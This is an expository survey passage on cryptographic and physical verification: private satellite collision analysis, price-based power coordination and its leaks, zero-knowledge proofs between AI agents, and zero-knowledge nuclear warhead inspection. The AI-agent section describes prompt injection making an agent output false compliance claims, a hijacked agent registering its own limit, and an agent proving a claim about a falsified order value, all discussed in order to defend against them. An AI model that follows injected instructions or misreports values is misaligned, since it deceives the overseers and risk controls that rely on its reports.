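Suppose R is 10 metres, the predicted miss distance is 200 metres, and the operators have agreed that one of them will move its satellite if P exceeds 1 in 10,000.

| Standard deviation in each direction | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 1,000 metres | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 100 metres | about 1 in 1,500 |
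| 20 metres | practically zero |

With rough tracking data, the operators would do nothing. Better data might show that they should move, or that there is no danger. The operators usually have the better data.

In *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis*, Kamm and Willemson (2013) showed that servers holding secret shares of the orbits can do this calculation. They used Sharemind, a system from the Estonian company Cybernetica in which three servers each hold one share of every number. Because the calculation requires more than addition and multiplication, they also built secure versions of division, square roots, exponentials and the error function, which gives areas under a bell curve and so evaluates one of the two integrals.

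The arithmetic is slow because of the way computers store real numbers. A floating-point number consists of digits and an exponent, as in 5.2 × 10³. To add 3.1 × 10¹ to it, a computer rewrites the smaller number as 0.031 × 10³ so that the decimal points line up. The length of that shift reveals how far apart the exponents are, so a secure protocol has to shift the digits without any server learning how far. Krips and Willemson's *Hybrid Model of Fixed and Floating Point Numbers in Secure Multiparty Computations* describes this operation as very resource-intensive and says secure floating-point addition is slower than multiplication. It reports that the original method took about 11 seconds to compute a single 32-bit square root, but computed 32 per second in batches of 10,000, because many calculations can share the same exchange of messages.

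Fixed-point numbers, which always have the same number of digits after the point, take much less computation to add because each server adds only its own shares. But Krips warns in *Improving performance of secure real-number operations* (2019) that they overflow or become too imprecise if the programmer misjudges the size of the data, and that choosing where to put the point can itself leak information. Krips and Willemson's compromise keeps floating-point numbers but does part of the work on their digits in fixed-point form. It made square roots up to 18 times faster and exponentials up to twice as fast.

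Satellite work needs precise positions, but orbit files often give one only once a minute, so the software has to estimate the path in between. Varkel (2026), in *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat*, tested this on secret-shared European Space Agency (ESA) data by removing a known point and reconstructing it from its neighbours. A straight line between the two nearest points missed by 15 kilometres on average, a curve through four points by 22 metres, and a curve through six points by 3 centimetres. Only the six-point curve met the one-metre target, but each extra point requires more secure multiplications and divisions.

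Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, built a protocol that two operators can run without outside servers, in "a few minutes" on an ordinary laptop. They proved it secure against an honest-but-curious operator and described how to add authentication codes that force honest behaviour. However, Archer, Bogdanov and colleagues (2018), in *From Keys to Databases*, estimate that a two-party protocol that resists malicious behaviour is usually at least ten times slower than a three-party protocol that assumes everyone follows the rules and no two parties collude.

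A few minutes is fast enough for one pair of satellites when the operators have days of warning. But ESA counts about 17,610 satellites still in space, which makes 155 million pairs. At three minutes a pair, one laptop would need almost 900 years to check them all. Operators would have to use public tracking data to pick out the close approaches and save the secure calculation for those.

Satellites that work near each other have less time to check for collisions. In *The Final Security Frontier*, Brandon, Stillman and colleagues tested collision avoidance for satellites within 500 kilometres of each other on radiation-tolerant processors. The two-party calculation took 7.38 seconds, within their 30-second limit, assuming both satellites follow the protocol. They saved time by hiding mainly the covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain the satellite's position estimate is and can reveal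 what sensors it carries. They argue that earlier researchers hid positions unnecessarily, because ground stations can already measure them. This seems right for satellites already near each other, but an operator may still want to hide where its satellite will go next.

Their protocol also shows how a result can leak an input. It outputs a steering command to one satellite, which supplied all the private inputs except the other satellite's covariance matrix, so it can work backwards from the command to search for the matrix's entries. Brandon and colleagues add random noise to the less important digits of the command, which is tolerable because some thrusters are only accurate to within 1–5%. The noise prevents exact recovery, but an approximate matrix can still leak.

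### What operators use instead

Satellite operators mostly rely on sharing data through a body they trust. According to the Space Data Association's *10 Years of Change in SSA* (2020), its Space Data Center had by then spent ten years giving operators collision-avoidance information based on shared data. Governments also publish tracking data but withhold some of it. SpaceNews reports that withholding data for privacy can make the published data less accurate. It also reports that a 2021 paper from ESA's Space Debris Office found general dissatisfaction with the quality and timeliness of the available data.

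The main attempt to replace the trusted body is ShareSat, which Cybernetica is developing with ESA funding. Valdma and Veskus (2025), in *Decade of Advancement*, describe it as a faster and more accurate successor to Kamm and Willemson's prototype. It reveals which two objects are involved, the probability of a collision, and the time of closest approach. In October 2025, Cybernetica (2025) said that the system had been validated in a laboratory, and it advertised for a collision-avoidance service willing to integrate it. Lage, Hörmann and colleagues (2025), at the German Aerospace Center, have proposed a different method, which uses homomorphic encryption.

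So more than a decade after the first demonstration, the technology still had no operational user. Speed doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Dan Bogdanov, Cybernetica's chief scientific officer, named building international trust as a challenge alongside the technical work. Three-server systems need operators to agree on three organisations that won't collude, which may be nearly as hard as agreeing on one they all trust.

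### Coordinating through a price

With a shared power line, checking the total is easy. The hard part is dividing the power well when nobody will say how much it is worth to them. Let fᵢ(xᵢ) be the cost to party i of getting only xᵢ units. The parties want to minimise

f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) subject to x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ b

while each fᵢ stays private. The standard method is to put a price λ on each unit and add it to the objective:

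Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + λ(Σ xᵢ − b) = Σ [fᵢ(xᵢ) + λxᵢ] − λb

Each square bracket now contains only one party's choice. A coordinator can therefore announce λ, and each party can privately find the xᵢ that minimises its own bracket. If the answers add up to too much, the coordinator raises the price, and if they add up to too little it lowers it:

new λ = max(0, λ + α(Σ xᵢ − b))

where α sets the size of the step. The coordinator needs only the sum of the answers, which it can get through secure aggregation.

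To see that this finds the best split, suppose the price settles at a λ above zero where the answers add up to exactly b. Take any other plan y₁, …, yₙ that respects the limit. Each party's xᵢ is its best response to λ, so Σ fᵢ(yᵢ) + λΣ yᵢ is at least Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + λb. Since Σ yᵢ is at most b, Σ fᵢ(yᵢ) is at least Σ fᵢ(xᵢ).

For example, suppose two depots that charge electric vehicles share a line that can carry 11 units. Depot A would like 8 units and has the cost function ½(x − 8)². Depot B would like 6 and has the cost function (x − 6)². At price λ, A's best answer is 8 − λ and B's is 6 − λ/2. With α = 0.5 and a starting price of zero, the coordination goes like this:

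| Round | Price | A's answer | B's answer | Sum | Over the limit by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5.25 | 11.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 6.125 | 5.06 | 11.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 6.03 | 5.02 | 11.05 | 0.05 |
| Limit | 2 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 0 |

The total is too high in every round, so the depots must finish negotiating before they draw any power. If the price instead starts high, at λ = 4, the totals are 8, 10.25 and 10.81, and every intermediate plan is safe.

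If α is more than about 1.33 in this example, the price swings further from the answer each round. The method can also fail if a party's demand jumps, as it does for a machine that is either on or off, because the total may then move back and forth across the limit and never settle.

### What the answers reveal

In each round, a party picks the xᵢ at which one more unit would save it exactly λ. This means fᵢ′(xᵢ) = −λ, so each answer reveals the slope of the private cost function at one point. Anyone who sees enough answers can recover fᵢ from these slopes, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any decision. For A's quadratic function, the first two rounds are enough. The slope is 0 at 8 units and −1.5 at 6.5 units, so the function must be ½(x − 8)² plus a constant.

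Prices remove much of the ambiguity that hampers inverse reinforcement learning, because the coordinator knows exactly what incentive it added and can change it at will to test the party's preferences in each round.

Secure aggregation hides the individual answers from the coordinator, but it doesn't stop two depots from working out each other's answers. A doesn't need to see the sum. If it knows b and α, it can infer from the price rise from 0 to 1.5 that demand was 3 units over the limit, or 14 in total. Subtracting its own 8 gives B's answer of 6. The next price lets A calculate B's next answer, 5.25, and from the two answers A can work out B's cost function.

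The depots could instead run the whole negotiation inside a secure computation and reveal to each depot only the final price and its own share. A would then learn just one point, that B's slope at 5 units is −2. But if they negotiate every day with different limits, A will learn more points.

Han, Topcu and Pappas studied this leak for electric-vehicle charging in *Differentially Private Distributed Constrained Optimization* (2017). Their coordinator adds random noise to the signals it broadcasts so that nobody can confidently infer one driver's charging needs from them. They bounded how far the noise pushes the schedule from the best one, and in their simulations stronger privacy led to worse schedules.

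Noise distorts a large group's total proportionally much less than a small group's. Suppose 10,000 cars share a limit of 20,000 kilowatts, each car draws at most 7 kilowatts, and the coordinator adjusts the price 20 times. If the coordinator adds noise to each total by the standard method, with ε = 1 for the whole negotiation, the noise has a standard deviation of about 200 kilowatts per round, or 1% of the limit. For the two depots, as for the three developers, the noise would overwhelm the total.

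Noise also makes it possible to exceed the limit unnoticed, because the coordinator can no longer be sure of the true total. With the 10,000 cars, the coordinator would have to aim about 870 kilowatts (4%) below the limit to keep the chance of a hidden overload in the final round under one in a thousand. Such a margin can raise costs sharply when power is scarce. If the two depots aimed for 10.4 units instead of 11, their combined cost would rise 44%, from 3 to 4.32.

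*Private Optimization Without Constraint Violations* (Muñoz Medina, Syed and colleagues, 2021) addresses a related problem, in which the private information determines the limits themselves. Its algorithm always stays within the true limits but loses some efficiency, and the paper proves that no differentially private algorithm can lose much less. For a safety limit, this kind of guarantee is probably worth the loss.

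### Proofs between AI agents

AI agents increasingly pass work to one another, and the receiving agent often needs to verify that a request follows some rule. Today the sending agent usually provides either the underlying data or just a statement that it has checked. The statement is weak evidence, because an attacker can hide instructions in text the agent reads (a prompt injection) and make it output any claim.

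Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system in which agents exchange proofs. In the main example, a trading agent proposes a $7.35 million order for a client whose limit is $10 million. A risk-control agent has to confirm that the order is within the limit, but doesn't need its exact size.

1. The risk agent's side issues a fresh random number for this request, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.
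2. The trading agent's software publishes a Pedersen commitment to the order's value v.
3. Because such commitments can be added and subtracted unopened, the verifier computes a commitment to $10 million − v for itself.
4. The trading side proves that v and $10 million − v both lie between 0 and 2³² cents, about $43 million. This shows that v is within the limit, as in the Prio example.
5. A small program with no language model in it, called the gateway, checks the proof and records the result.

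On one ordinary processor core, a proof that a hidden number lies in such a range took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to check, and was 608 bytes long. Checking a limit takes two range statements, so the total time and size should be up to about twice as large. The time is still negligible compared with how long a language model takes to write a sentence.

Gopalakrishna also ran eleven attack tests. The gateway rejected altered proofs, proofs reused for another order, and rules that the organisation's policy team hadn't signed. Without the signature requirement, a hijacked agent could register its own limit that every order would meet. In one test, 2,000 attempts to forge part of a proof all failed, though Gopalakrishna rightly calls this a check on the software and relies on the underlying mathematics for the security argument.

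The experiments concern agents within one organisation. The same proofs would work between organisations, but the organisations would also need ways to establish each other's identity and legal responsibility. The proofs cover only rules that reduce to arithmetic or to checking whether something is on a list, so they can't show that a message is appropriate for a client or that two agents are safe to combine. Some information still leaks from the traffic, since a burst of limit checks suggests that someone is trading heavily.

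A limit on each order applies to that order alone, so ten orders of $9 million would all pass. The same commitments could support a limit on the total. The three AI developers in the earlier example could each commit to a compute figure and prove that it isn't negative. Anyone could then add the three commitments to get a commitment to the total. To prove that the total is under 100, a prover must know both the total and the sum of the random numbers used in the commitments. Secure aggregation could supply both, but the prover would learn that the total is 95.

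### A valid proof about a false number

A trading agent with a $12.5 million order can't prove that the order is below a $10 million limit, but it can commit to a false figure of $7.35 million and prove that this is below the limit. This is again the problem of input truthfulness, which Gopalakrishna considers the main limitation of the approach, rather than the overhead of proofs.

The simplest remedy is to run the proving software next to the database of orders and have the database sign the commitment. The agent then never handles the value, so a prompt injection can't change it. If that isn't possible, the database can sign the value and send it to the agent, but the agent will see it.

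A third remedy uses a secure enclave, which reads the database, makes the commitment, and issues a signed statement of which program it ran. An attacker might try to combine a genuine statement with a proof about some other number. To prevent this, Gopalakrishna includes a hash of the commitment and the request in the enclave's statement, and a hash of the statement in the proof, so verification fails if either the statement or the proof is swapped.

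So far, this has run only with a software stand-in for the enclave. Anyone can derive the stand-in's signing key from public information, so the test shows that the steps work together but provides no security. Real hardware would still leave a gap, because the enclave's statement shows which program read the number, but not where the number came from. Some enclaves have no network connection and receive all their data through the host computer, which could give them false records. The enclave would therefore need its own encrypted connection to the database, and the approved program would need a built-in way to recognise the real database.

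Even then, the proofs help only if an agent can't reach the trading system without one. This is the coverage problem again, within a single company's software.

### When lying pays

Cryptography can't verify that a party's answers reflect its real preferences, so it helps to work out when a party would gain by lying. Suppose depot A pretends to want 14 units instead of 8, and answers each price λ by requesting 14 − λ units. The price settles at 6, A gets the full 8 units it wants, and B gets 3. A's cost falls from 2 to 0, while B's rises from 1 to 9. Together they still draw 11 units, so lying about an objective in this way shifts the burden onto others without breaking the line's limit.

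Charging the depots the price per unit stops this exaggeration but rewards them for understating their demand. An honest A would pay 12 for its 6 units and bear a cost of 2 for going short, for a total of 14. If it pretends to want only 5 units, the two demands fit on the line, the price falls to zero, and A bears only a cost of 4.5 for going short. This incentive to lie is large with two participants but almost disappears with thousands, because none of them can move the price much.

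The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a payment rule from economics, makes honesty each party's best strategy even when there are only two parties. Each party pays for the harm its presence causes the others. Without A, B would get its 6 units and bear no cost. If A is honest, B gets 5 and bears a cost of 1, so A pays 1.

| What A claims to want | A's share | A's own cost | Payment for harm to B | A's total |
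|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 8 (the truth) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 11 | 7 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 14 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A's total is its own cost plus B's, which is what the coordinator minimises when it has true information. But someone has to calculate the payments from the private cost functions, so this step would also need secure computation. Even then, A can work out B's loss from the payment. Parties that collude can still cheat, and rivals who want a safety limit may be unwilling to pay each other.

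Lying about actions is more dangerous. If A agrees to 6 units and draws 8, the line carries 13. A meter that both sides trust solves this. Where continuous metering isn't possible, inspections and fines can work if the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine exceeds the gain. A saves 2 by taking the extra power, so if inspectors catch it one time in ten, the fine must be more than 20.

Satellite operators have a strong reason to tell the truth, since a collision destroys both satellites, but they also have some reason to lie, because the operator that moves uses up fuel. In the earlier example, an operator that overstated its uncertainty could raise the combined standard deviation from 100 metres to 1,000. This would lower the calculated risk from 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 20,000, and neither satellite would have to move. Radar can check a reported position, but according to Brandon and colleagues,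 outsiders can't measure the uncertainty accurately enough to check it.

An operator could also enter a series of invented orbits and use the risk calculated for each to find a rival's satellite. Checking each orbit against public tracking data would block the crudest attempts, and limiting queries would slow the rest.

For AI agents, a signed database record is good evidence within one company, because the risk team and the database administrators work for the same employer. It is weaker evidence between companies, because a dishonest firm can sign a false record. An outsider would want a second record from someone with the opposite interest. For example, a buyer and a seller both record the price of a trade. If each commits to its figure, they can prove that the two figures match without showing the price to anyone else, and the check fails only if they collude on a false price.

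## Nuclear warheads: inspecting an object without learning its design

Arms inspectors who can measure an object directly don't have to rely on the other side's records, but a good enough measurement of a nuclear warhead would also show how it works. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) explains that nuclear-armed states treat a warhead's materials and their amounts as military secrets, and that many experts read the Non-Proliferation Treaty as forbidding disclosure. The host (the country that owns the warhead) therefore has to prove that the object is a genuine warhead without revealing those details.

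### What treaties have verified

Past treaties avoided this problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large enough to see. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) traces the approach from SALT I in 1972, which relied on satellites, through the INF Treaty of 1987, which used on-site inspections, to New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in total.

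New START inspectors could check the declared number of warheads by choosing a missile and counting the covered objects on its front end, but they couldn't look under the covers. If the host said an object was not a warhead, inspectors could measure it with a neutron detector to confirm that it wasn't nuclear. These measurements revealed nothing about weapon design because inspectors took them only on objects declared non-nuclear.

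According to Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013), the American and Russian arsenals shrank from more than 60,000 warheads to about 16,000 without anyone verifying what was inside them. The treaties didn't need such checks because they didn't require either country to dismantle warheads. A treaty that did would have to prevent the inspected country from handing over dummies and keeping the real weapons. Inspectors also can't learn much about short-range nuclear weapons by counting launchers, since the same aircraft and missiles can carry conventional warheads. Perry cites a US government estimate that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 short-range nuclear warheads.

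Even the old checks have now lapsed. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that by late September no nuclear arms control treaty between the two countries remained in effect and talks on a replacement had not begun. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November that nuclear risks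 should be reduced, but this is a statement of principle with nothing to verify.

### Information barriers

The traditional proposal for inspecting real warheads is an information barrier, a device that takes a sensitive measurement and shows the inspector only yes or no. A radiation detector measures the object in its container, a computer compares the readings with agreed criteria, and a green or red light comes on.

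The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, planned inspections of this kind for Russian and American weapon material, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as inspector. According to *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012), the initiative set out to confirm only three attributes: that the object contained plutonium, that the plutonium exceeded a minimum mass, and that its mix of isotopes was within limits. (Isotopes are variants of an element with different atomic weights, and weapons need plutonium that is mostly plutonium-239.) A Russian laboratory in Sarov built a prototype inspection system with American help and demonstrated it in 2009, but no inspection agreement has used it.

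Britain and Norway began working together on the same problem in 2007. They designed an information barrier that measured gamma rays with a germanium detector and showed a red or green light. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, so that Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a warhead and Britain sent the inspectors. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium, so the exercise tested the procedures around the information barrier, such as seals and escorts, more than the barrier's ability to recognise a weapon. The two governments concluded that a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such work without learning how to make them.

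An information barrier has to satisfy two parties who distrust each other. The host must check that the barrier can't leak secrets before agreeing to use it, a step Glaser and colleagues call certification. The inspector needs to know that the host hasn't tampered with the device before believing its green light, and they call this check authentication. Both checks are hard, and each side's precautions make the other's check harder. The host normally supplies the parts and stores the device between inspections, which gives it many chances to alter the device. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the host won't let the inspector open it, because it may still hold classified data.

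In *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of an Institute of Nuclear Materials Management workshop, Philippe, Glaser and colleagues describe how a host could cheat. A hidden circuit could turn the light green only at a certain temperature, so an inspector testing the device under other conditions would find nothing wrong. Someone could also sabotage individual transistors by changing the impurities in the silicon, a change that examiners at the time had no reliable way to detect. One defence is to build ten copies of each circuit, let the inspector pick one for the inspection, and take the rest apart. This protects against circuits that the host swaps in later, but not against an undetectable flaw that the factory puts in all ten. Philippe and colleagues accept that the British and Norwegian work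 shows strong barriers are possible, but doubt that any electronic device could convince a "truly skeptical" host and inspector.

Once both sides have agreed on which attributes to check, the host knows exactly which fakes will pass. If the device checks for at least 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium and a real warhead contains 4, the host could submit half the plutonium from each warhead and keep the other half. It is stricter to compare each object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, but a detailed comparison produces even more sensitive data for the barrier to protect.

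### Proving that two objects match

Glaser, Barak and Goldston found a way to make the comparison without recording the sensitive data. They published the protocol in *Nature* in 2014 and explain it with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. Suppose each cup holds 37. Out of Bob's sight, Alice puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket, and then counts 100 marbles in each. Alice would have made the total 100 whatever number the cups held, so Bob learns only that they match.

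Suppose Alice is lying and the cups hold 37 and 30. She can prepare buckets of 63 and 70, but Bob chooses which cup goes into which bucket. Half the time, he chooses the pairing she planned for and finds 100 in both buckets. Otherwise, he finds 107 and 93 and knows that she lied. As with the coloured balls, repeating the test makes him more likely to catch her. Over k rounds with fresh buckets, his chance is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is about 97% for five rounds.

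For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. A generator fires fast neutrons at the object, and an array of detectors behind it counts those that get through. Fewer get through where the object is thick or dense, so the counts form a kind of X-ray picture, which is the secret. Each detector is a tube of gel filled with tiny droplets, and a neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in place, so a detector can start with some bubbles and add more later, and it has no electronics to tamper with. The procedure in Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, runs roughly as follows:

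1. The two sides agree on a number, Nmax, usually the bubble count that a detector would reach with nothing in the beam.
2. The inspector announces which orientations of the object and which detector positions she wants to measure.
3. Out of her sight, the host exposes two matching sets of detectors to neutrons until each detector holds Nmax minus the count that a real warhead would add. The host then wraps them so that nobody can see the bubbles.
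4. The inspector chooses which detectors to put behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under inspection.
5. The neutron source runs for the agreed dose.
6. The inspector unwraps the detectors and counts the bubbles. If the objects match, every count is close to Nmax.

The following invented numbers show the effect for three detectors with Nmax = 1,000.

| Position of detector | Bubbles a real warhead would add | Preload | Total for a real warhead | Total for a fake that lets 10% more neutrons through |
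|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the densest part | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,030 |
| Behind a thinner part | 560 | 440 | 1,000 | 1,056 |
| Beside the warhead | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The 2012 design hid the picture with random masks, much like those in secure aggregation. Two detector arrays would start with identical random values from 0 to 7 and add their counts to them, wrapping round to 0 after 7. Subtracting one array from the other would cancel the masks and leave only the differences between the objects. No such detector existed, and a count of bubbles can't wrap round, so the later version fills each detector up to a fixed total.

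### Why the noise reveals nothing

Neutrons arrive at random, so the counts vary. A detector that collects 1,000 bubbles on average will typically be off by about the square root of 1,000, or 32. This variation could reveal information about the warhead even if the averages didn't. If the host could place exactly 440 bubbles in a detector, only the 560 from the measurement would vary, typically by 24. Behind the densest part of the warhead, where the measurement adds only 300, the count would typically vary by 17. An inspector who repeated the measurement often enough would find the same average everywhere, but the differences in variation would reveal the warhead's outline.

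The host avoids this by making the preload with neutrons too, so that it has the same kind of randomness as the measurement. Counts of independent random events follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, and its mean is the sum of their means. A preload averaging 440 plus a measurement averaging 560 therefore has the same distribution as 700 plus 300, which is Poisson with a mean of 1,000. The inspector could have generated such numbers without inspecting anything, so the protocol passes the simulator test for zero knowledge.

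The guarantee holds only for an honest host. If the object is a fake, the final counts show part of the difference between the fake and the real warhead. Glaser and colleagues see this as an extra reason not to cheat, but an honest mistake would leak information in the same way.

### Which fakes the simulations caught

The random variation also limits which fakes the inspector can detect. In the table above, the fake adds 30 bubbles behind the densest part, which is less than the normal variation of one detector. To detect it, the inspector has to combine many detectors or collect more bubbles, because the typical error falls from 3.2% of the count at 1,000 bubbles to 0.6% at 32,000.

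Glaser and colleagues simulated inspections of the British Test Object, a set of rings of different materials that weapon laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment. The object contains 7.75 kilograms of tungsten and no nuclear material. For the simulated fakes, they replaced all the tungsten with lead. They set the test to wrongly flag 5% of valid objects, which the inspector would then retest. With Nmax = 1,000, readings from 60 to 65 detectors were enough to miss fewer than 1% of the fakes.

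Small changes are much harder to detect. In the INMM paper, Philippe and colleagues simulated replacing only 7% of the tungsten with lead and found that catching the swap 95% of the time could take a count of 32,000 per detector. They call this estimate conservative because it leaves out detectors at the side of the object, which would pick up scattered neutrons and neutrons from fission. In the 2012 simulations, a plutonium shell could be distinguished from one missing 800 grams, one made of plutonium oxide, and one made of lead.

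Substituting one isotope for another is a more serious problem. Fast neutrons split uranium-235, which a bomb needs, about as readily as uranium-238, which is cheap and can't replace it, so a picture taken with them barely distinguishes the two. The side detectors would help, because the fission rate falls by about half when uranium-238 replaces uranium-235. Reactor-grade plutonium emits more neutrons on its own than weapons-grade plutonium, which the same detectors could measure with the source switched off. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) also simulated a beam of slower neutrons on two plutonium spheres, containing 93.7% and 81.2% plutonium-239. The picture of a bare sphere shows hardly any structure, but even its average of about 1,540 bubbles would be secret, so they set Nmax at 10,000 to hide it.

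### The experiment with metal cubes

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reported the first physical test, two years after the *Nature* paper. The team built a reference object from two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium and hid it under an aluminium hood. They used a row of seven bubble detectors, one orientation, and one neutron energy. Each exposure took about four minutes, and they added up ten per object to reach an Nmax of 1,191.

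To decide whether an object matched, they squared each detector's difference from Nmax, divided it by the expected variance, and added up the seven results. A valid object should score about 7.

| Object under the hood | Score | Chance that a valid object would score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern flipped left to right | 453 | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
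| One steel cube added | 133 | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube missing | 88 | 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One aluminium cube in place of steel | 18 | 1.3% |

The last fake would fail a test that rejects the most unusual 5% of valid objects but pass one that rejects only the most unusual 1%. Philippe and colleagues recommend repeating the test or using a stricter criterion for differences this small.

The experiment also uncovered a subtle leak. The host has to measure the reference to prepare the preloads, and the size of the random error in that measurement depends on the secret count. Over many inspections, this extra variation could reveal something about the warhead. The host can make the variation as small as it likes by taking more pictures of its own warheads beforehand, so the problem seems manageable.

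Philippe and colleagues also worked out the odds when the inspector tests several objects at once. Suppose there are ten, including the reference, and the host prepares ten sets of detectors. A cheating host does best with either one fake or nine, and a matching number of fake preloads. The inspector then assigns the sets exactly as the host hoped with probability 1/10. If any pairing is wrong, suppose that the measurement still misses it 10% of the time. The host escapes with probability

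1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10) = 0.19,

which falls below 1% after three independent rounds. With five fakes, the chance of a lucky assignment would be only 1 in 252.

### Methods that can tell isotopes apart

Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started from the isotope problem. Their 2016 paper, *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, proposed a method based on nuclear resonance fluorescence. The nuclei of each isotope absorb gamma rays at a few precise energies and re-emit them, so those energies identify the isotope.

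A beam containing a wide range of energies first passes through the warhead. The more uranium-238 the warhead contains, for example, the fewer gamma rays remain at uranium-238's energies. The beam then hits a foil that also contains uranium-238, which absorbs some of the remaining gamma rays and gives them off towards shielded detectors. For each energy, the height of the peak that the detectors record is roughly proportional to

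e^(−μD) × (1 − e^(−νX)),

where D is the thickness of uranium in the warhead, X is the thickness in the foil, and μ and ν describe how strongly the materials absorb. The host keeps X secret, so the inspector can't work out D from the height of one peak. But if the foil stays the same, a warhead and a fake with less uranium produce different peaks.

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes a test of this on stand-ins for warheads. The genuine objects were plates of depleted uranium, 3.18 millimetres thick or twice that, between layers of plastic that represented explosives. The fakes contained lead with nearly the same weight per unit of area, so an ordinary radiograph would probably have missed the substitution. Measuring each object took about an hour with three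 detectors.

| Object compared with the reference | Difference in the uranium signal, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Same object, measured the next day | 1.7 |
| Thin object, lead for all the uranium (two runs) | 7.9 and 9.8 |
| Thick object, lead for all the uranium | 10.7 |
| Thick object, lead for half the uranium | 4.6 |

An alarm set at 3 standard deviations goes off for every fake but not for the genuine object. Most of the 1.7 came from overnight changes in the beam, so a treaty inspection would need a steadier beam to detect small substitutions.

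Real warheads are much thicker, and the isotopes that matter most in them give weaker signals. Estimates by Vavrek and colleagues imply that their equipment would have needed more than a year to measure the hardest published design, plutonium surrounded by uranium. They calculate that a purpose-built facility with a beam 200 times as strong and 30 detectors, costing around $5 million, could measure that design in about five hours per orientation and an all-uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes. An inspector would want to measure several orientations to rule out a fake that contains the right materials in the wrong shape.

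The MIT protocol isn't zero-knowledge, as Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge, because the inspector keeps real data. Each isotope produces several peaks, and each peak provides another equation in the same unknowns. With enough peaks, the inspector might solve for D. The remedy is to put extra plates of the same materials, also of secret thickness, in front of the warhead. The inspector can then learn at most the combined thickness, which is only an upper limit on the warhead's own.

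Later work at MIT replaced the gamma rays with neutrons of moderate energy. Different isotopes also absorb these neutrons at different energies. In simulations reported in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, a measurement could take less than a second. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment that used this approach to compare objects through a secret filter. According to its calculations, a filter with 1 to 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make the upper limits too loose to be useful to an inspector.

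### The Sandia review and the replies

In September 2014 a panel from two American weapons laboratories, mostly from Sandia, spent a day looking for faults in the *Nature* protocol. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes their findings. They liked the inspector's last-minute choice because it gives her confidence in the result without access to the equipment's secrets. They thought it would also be useful with other kinds of detector. But they found that the comparison with cryptography "breaks down quickly".

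A computer can repeat a digital proof thousands of times, but a neutron measurement may take tens of minutes to hours. The panel doubted that inspectors could make many more than a few tens of measurements per object. Philippe and colleagues calculated that testing ten objects together catches most cheats in very few rounds, which partly addresses this concern.

The panel's more troubling objection was that small errors could leak the design. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would unwrap the detectors and see the preloads, which are a negative of the secret picture. If the warhead were slightly out of position, its edges would appear as lines of high and low counts. Repeated inspections could reveal even an error too small to see in one. If a misalignment raised one detector's average count from 1,000 to 1,010, a single inspection wouldn't reveal it, but the average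 of 90 inspections would be off by three standard deviations.

As a remedy, the host could shuffle the detectors before the inspector reads them, so that she sees the counts without their positions. Glaser and colleagues had already suggested this in 2013. The panel proposed it too, but warned that the spread of the counts might still reveal something. In the later experiment, a separate neutron counter monitored the dose.

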